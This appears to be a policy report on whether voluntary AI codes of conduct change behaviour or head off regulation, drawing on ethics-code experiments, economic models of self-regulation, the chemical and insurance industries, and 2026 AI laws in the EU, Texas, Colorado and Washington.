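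Hospitals reported all these figures themselves. One hospital may count a careful study of thousands of patients as an evaluation, and another may count a short meeting about the vendor's results. The surveys also don't show how often a bad result led a hospital to change a threshold or stop using a model. They do provide a baseline for judging the 2025 guidance. If the guidance helps, the share of small and independent hospitals that test should now rise faster than the share of large ones.

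### Does reading a code change individual decisions?

Even in a firm with a good policy, individual employees decide whether to question a vendor's claims or label an image. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, affects such decisions.

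The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical dilemmas at work and asked what they would do. They told only some participants to consider the ACM's code. The two groups' answers did not differ detectably.

The study predates generative AI and measured what people said about imaginary situations. Participants read the code once, without training or colleagues who expected them to follow it. A workplace code might have a larger effect if managers referred to it regularly. Most developers may also have already known what the code recommended.

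A much larger experiment found that the effect of a promise depends on its wording. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) had 21,506 British and American participants play a game in which they could gain money by under-reporting their income for tax. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of tax people paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but the other 11 had no clear effect.

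Playing an online tax game is very different from working in a claims department, and participants took the oath immediately before they had a chance to cheat. An employee who signs an AI policy on the first day of a job may not remember it a year later. A reminder at the moment of decision would be closer to the experiment. For example, before an employee publishes an image, advertising software could prompt them to confirm that it does not need a label.

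Research on workplaces suggests that enforcing a code matters more than having one. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) pooled three decades of studies on unethical decisions at work. After allowing for other influences, it found that having a code had no detectable effect, but people in organisations that enforced their codes made fewer unethical choices. Most of the studies relied on surveys, and part of this difference may arise because well-run organisations both enforce their codes and hire more honest people.

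### What AI developers did with their promises

AI developers have also made voluntary promises, and researchers have followed these more closely than deployers' promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

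On average, the companies scored just over half of the possible points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average score there was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that a company had not disclosed evidence of meeting the commitment, though it may have met it in private. Companies have good reasons to keep security details to themselves. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the promises.

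This is only indirect evidence about deployers. Journalists, governments and researchers watch the leading developers closely, and there are few enough of them to compare one by one. Hardly anyone outside a medium-sized insurer or recruitment agency knows which AI systems it uses, so it has less to lose by breaking a promise. Its promises may also be much easier to keep, because naming a responsible manager or asking a vendor for its test results takes far less effort than protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service.

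## Do codes delay regulation or prepare for it?

A code can both delay regulation and prepare for it. British insurers used voluntary promises to hold off a consumer law for decades, and the law that Parliament finally passed largely followed what good insurers were already doing. Judging any case means separating two effects that often occur together. The threat of a law can make firms behave better even without a code, and a code can make a law less likely even if firms' behaviour doesn't improve.

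### How much must firms improve to avoid a law?

The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this choice in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, firms first decide how much to improve voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to pay to organise a campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby over how strict the law will be. Firms that look ahead will improve just enough that the campaign isn't worth its cost.

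In an invented and simplified example, wrongly refused claims will cost insurers' customers 10 million euros. A law would prevent 8 million of this harm, but customers would have to spend 3 million to get it passed. If insurers voluntarily prevent 5 million of the harm, the law would add only 3 million more, which is no more than the campaign costs, so customers stay at home. In general,

voluntary improvement needed = harm the law would prevent − cost of the campaign.

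| Cost of the campaign (million euros) | Harm insurers must prevent voluntarily | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 or more | 0 | 10 |

Firms therefore have to do least where their victims find it hardest to organise. This is a bad sign for AI codes, because people whom software has wrongly flagged or rejected are scattered, and many never learn that software was involved. But a newspaper scandal or an established consumer group can quickly make a campaign easier to organise, so insurers may worry about a law even before anyone asks for one.

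### When does this leave society better off?

In the example, customers gain 5 million euros from either the law or the voluntary improvement. The law would bring them 8 million but cost them 3 million. Insurers might spend 3 million euros on obeying the law and 1 million on lobbying against it. If they can make the voluntary improvement for 1.5 million instead, they save 2.5 million and no one loses. Maxwell and his co-authors identify conditions under which everyone gains, once the costs of influencing policy are counted.

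The gain disappears if customers cannot see what firms do. If insurers publish a code that appears to prevent 5 million euros of harm but prevents only 1 million, customers will still call off the campaign, and they will be 4 million worse off than if they had gone ahead. Responsible Care shows that this can happen, as it seems to have reassured investors without making members' plants cleaner than non-members' plants.

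Society can also lose if the law would have helped people who were never going to campaign. Suppose it would have saved another 6 million euros for customers who are too poor, too ill or too few to organise. Insurers can avoid the law with a code that does nothing for these customers. The law's net value to society would have been 7 million euros, while the code's is 3.5 million.

A voluntary improvement is also easier to reverse than a law, although Colorado has just repealed one. Once campaigners have moved on to other issues, they may find it harder to start again than it was the first time, so firms can let their standards slip a little without provoking a new campaign.

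### Does the threat work, and does the code?

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the first effect with toxic emissions records from American states in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They measured the threat by membership in conservation groups, because people who already belong to a group can campaign more easily. Firms cut their toxic emissions more in states where membership was higher.

This supports the idea that the threat of a law changes conduct. But states with many conservationists may also have stricter inspectors, or residents who complain directly to the factory, and either could reduce emissions even if factories didn't fear new laws. The test also doesn't show whether the reductions kept laws from passing.

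*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, some of whom learned that companies had adopted a voluntary environmental programme. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

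An association is well placed to make such a claim because it can say that all its members have adopted a code. The experiments measured opinions, and an official answering a survey faces none of the pressure that follows a real scandal. Even so, the experiments are the best evidence that a code can weaken demand for a law, and they suggest that the code need not be very strict to do so.

### What did the chemical industry want?

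Givel (2007), in *Motivation of chemical industry social responsibility through Responsible Care*, studied the chemical industry's internal documents and concluded that Responsible Care's main goal was to change how the public saw the industry and to oppose stricter health and environmental laws. *Bibliometric Analysis of Corporate Social Responsibility and Its Impact on Community Health* also summarises this conclusion. PBS's *Trade Secrets* alleges that while the trade association promoted its promise to report members' performance publicly, large manufacturers were seeking legal guarantees that would let them keep many pollution and worker-exposure problems secret.

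Internal documents are good evidence of motive, because executives have less reason to make themselves look good in a memo than in a press release, but they are weaker evidence that the strategy succeeded. The US government regulated the industry further after 1989, and by 2002 its rules covered most of the activities in the original codes. The programme did not prevent these rules, though it may have delayed or weakened them.

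Industries do not always oppose regulation. Michaels (2007) described corporations and trade associations in one industry after another asking the Bush administration for federal rules. Some had realised that voluntary rules had failed and that consumers would reject their products without federal ones. Others wanted a federal rule that would override stricter state rules or end lawsuits.

### When a code becomes law

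The British case comes from insurance, which now has some of the most detailed AI codes. For most of the twentieth century, a British insurer could lawfully refuse a claim because an honest customer had not mentioned a fact that a prudent insurer would have wanted to know, even if nobody had asked about it. In 1977, insurers issued statements of practice promising not to use this power unreasonably, and Parliament left insurance out of a new act on unfair contract terms.

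The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, called for legislation in 1980. The government decided against it in 1986, after insurers agreed to strengthen their statements. Parliament changed the rule in 2012, so consumers now only have to take reasonable care when answering an insurer's questions. By then the industry's codes and the financial ombudsman already largely applied this standard.

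Both sides of the argument can fairly cite this history. Without the statements, Parliament might have acted decades earlier and given customers of the less scrupulous insurers a firmer legal right. But the delay gave the drafters rules that insurers had already used on real claims.

Legislators sometimes adopt a private code more directly. The large payment-card companies wrote a security standard for shops that accept their cards, and Nevada made it compulsory for those shops from 2010. Ohio offered an incentive instead in 2018, giving companies a defence against some lawsuits over stolen data if their security programme followed a recognised framework.

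Courts can also demand more than an industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A deployer that fully complies with a weak AI code cannot be sure that a court will find this sufficient.

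### What Article 95 offers

The EU's AI Act encourages codes of conduct but does little to reward them. Article 95, as amended by the Digital Omnibus of 2026 and reproduced on euaiact.com, provides for two kinds. One applies some or all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to systems that are not high-risk. The other can apply to any AI system and covers subjects such as staff training, environmental impact and the protection of vulnerable people.

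The Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, changed the article very little. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which prints the old and new wording together, the only addition requires authorities to consider the needs of small mid-caps (companies somewhat larger than small businesses) when they encourage codes.

An Article 95 code could matter for uses such as fraud detection. The Act lists pricing life and health insurance as a high-risk use, but not detecting suspicious claims. An insurers' association could therefore write a code that applies the high-risk rules on accuracy and human supervision to fraud detection software. Its members would get no presumption of compliance or promise of a smaller fine in return, whereas signatories of the EU's transparency code can more easily show that they obey the law.

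This makes an Article 95 code weak protection against regulation and a weak incentive. Such a code could help prepare a law if associations took the article's call for performance indicators seriously, because legislators would then have figures on which rules worked. However, the article does not oblige associations to publish these figures.

### A warning to Dutch insurers

The Dutch insurers' framework goes beyond Article 95, but their regulator still wants more. On 21 May 2026, Hanzo van Beusekom (2026), a board member of the markets regulator AFM, spoke to the insurers' association about personalised premiums. He imagined waking up to a message that his health premium had risen by 12 euros because he had been moving less and going to bed late. He said such pricing can reward careful people, but someone with a chronic illness might see their premium rise every month until they could no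 longer afford insurance.

Van Beusekom admitted that the line between sharing risks and personalising them is not always clear. He warned insurers that politicians might step in if they did not find that line themselves, and urged them not to wait for legislation.

In the model's terms, the speech raised the threat of a law to get more from the code. This may work, since insurers have reason to believe a regulator who says politicians are losing patience. But the framework only requires insurers to "strive" to keep as many customers as possible insurable, so they could respond with a few reassuring examples and leave their pricing unchanged.

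Van Beusekom called the framework praiseworthy but asked whether foreign insurers, which are increasingly common, would follow it. If a foreign competitor can use pricing methods that members have given up, the members lose business. They might then prefer a law, which would bind everyone. In this way, a code that firms wrote to avoid some regulation can lead them to support regulation.

### The defence in Texas and its disappearance in Colorado

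American states have tried giving firms a legal reason to follow a recognised framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. A company is not liable under it if the company discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a nationally or internationally recognised AI risk framework, such as that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

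An association's code might qualify as such a framework, but the act does not settle this. A two-page guide to labelling advertisements almost certainly would not qualify. The defence also has limited value because the act mostly prohibits intentional misuse, such as developing a system in order to discriminate, which few deployers would do by accident. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. Bracy (2026) reports in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Texans elected a Democrat, Nathan Johnson, to that post in November 2026. Enforcement may therefore change even if the text of the act does not.

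Colorado's 2024 act would have gone further by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to manage risks and assess their systems' impact. It would also have offered a defence to deployers that followed a recognised framework and corrected their own violations. The act never took effect because the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original's start date of 30 June, as Morrison Foerster (2026) reported.

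The law replacing the Colorado AI Act drops the compulsory risk management and impact assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). From 1 January 2027, deployers must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. The reviewer must have authority to overrule the system and must not simply defer to it. Until 2030, firms will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general acts, whether or not they follow a framework.

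Insurers also get lighter treatment because the new law excludes certain uses of software to prevent fraud and generally deems insurers compliant if they are subject to Colorado's existing insurance law on algorithms. The insurer with the fraud-detection system may therefore owe its Colorado customers very little under the new law.

The law requires vendors to give other deployers a description of their system's training data, known limits and proper use, which voluntary guides could only recommend. The Future of Privacy Forum's hiring guidance recommends much the same disclosures, and its first edition came out before either Colorado act. The guidance may have helped legislators see what was feasible, but they could also have drawn up a similar list independently.

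Colorado also shows that industry can weaken a law without offering a code in exchange. Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the change to extensive industry pushback and a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI, which could still delay the new law. The governor had also wanted a simpler act from the start. Because a legislature can weaken a law when no code is on offer, it is hard to be confident that a code was the cause when a law is weakened elsewhere.

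The repeal makes it possible to measure what the threat of a law does. In May, Colorado deployers that had been preparing impact assessments in early 2026 lost their legal reason to finish them, while the association codes did not change. If most of these firms stopped, they had been doing the work because of the law. If firms covered by a code continued more often than similar firms outside it, the code would deserve some credit.

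### Washington's attempts to override the states

Lawyers in the United States also use "pre-emption" to mean a federal law overriding state laws. If such a law set no federal rules to replace the state ones, it would remove much of the threat of regulation that makes firms take codes seriously.

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws but removed it from the budget bill (Zarelli, *What to Expect in AI Regulation in 2026*). That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to identify "onerous" state laws and set up a group of government lawyers to challenge them. By May 2026, key parts of this plan had stalled, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). A White House framework published that March urged Congress to act but did not itself change the law (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts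 Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026).

Two drafts followed in Congress. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a three-year limit on state AI laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The limit would apply to laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*), so states could presumably still regulate how an employer or insurer uses them. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft that would override state AI laws and place a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

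The federal government has had little success in court so far. The Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on software that creates fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue. xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The ruling leaves the larger constitutional question open.

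Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats' victory in the November elections has made strong federal legislation much more likely. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must still survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. For now, American deployers face widely differing state laws and uncertainty about a federal one. The model predicts the most voluntary activity in roughly this situation.

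### How associations use their codes in politics

The clearest example of an association linking its AI code to legislation is the IAB's message to members that adopting its framework early would help the industry avoid regulatory mandates. The IAB was openly stating the strategy that Maxwell and his co-authors describe. New York's law on AI-generated performers still took effect in June, but the state had passed it before the framework appeared, so the law is a poor test of whether the strategy works.

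The large technology associations have argued differently. Mintz (2025) reports that they publicly supported a federal override of state AI laws for the sake of uniform standards. They do not need a code to make that argument, because they are asking for one set of rules in place of many. Their argument is closer to the lobbying that Michaels described in 2007 than to the chemical industry's use of Responsible Care.

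In Britain, industry codes and government policy are less separate. The Advertising Association worked with the government on its guide, which builds on principles that two other advertising bodies published in 2023. Osborne Clarke (2026) calls the guide a "regulator-aligned benchmark". It mostly explains how existing data protection, equality and consumer law applies to AI, so it could help firms comply. The government's involvement could also make ministers feel that they have dealt with the subject. There is no good evidence yet of which effect is larger.

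Using a code in this way is increasingly risky for the firms behind it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies that build or use AI to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Cautious lawyers may respond by making the next codes vaguer. But a firm that has told legislators it follows a code will find it harder to explain a breach to a congressional committee.
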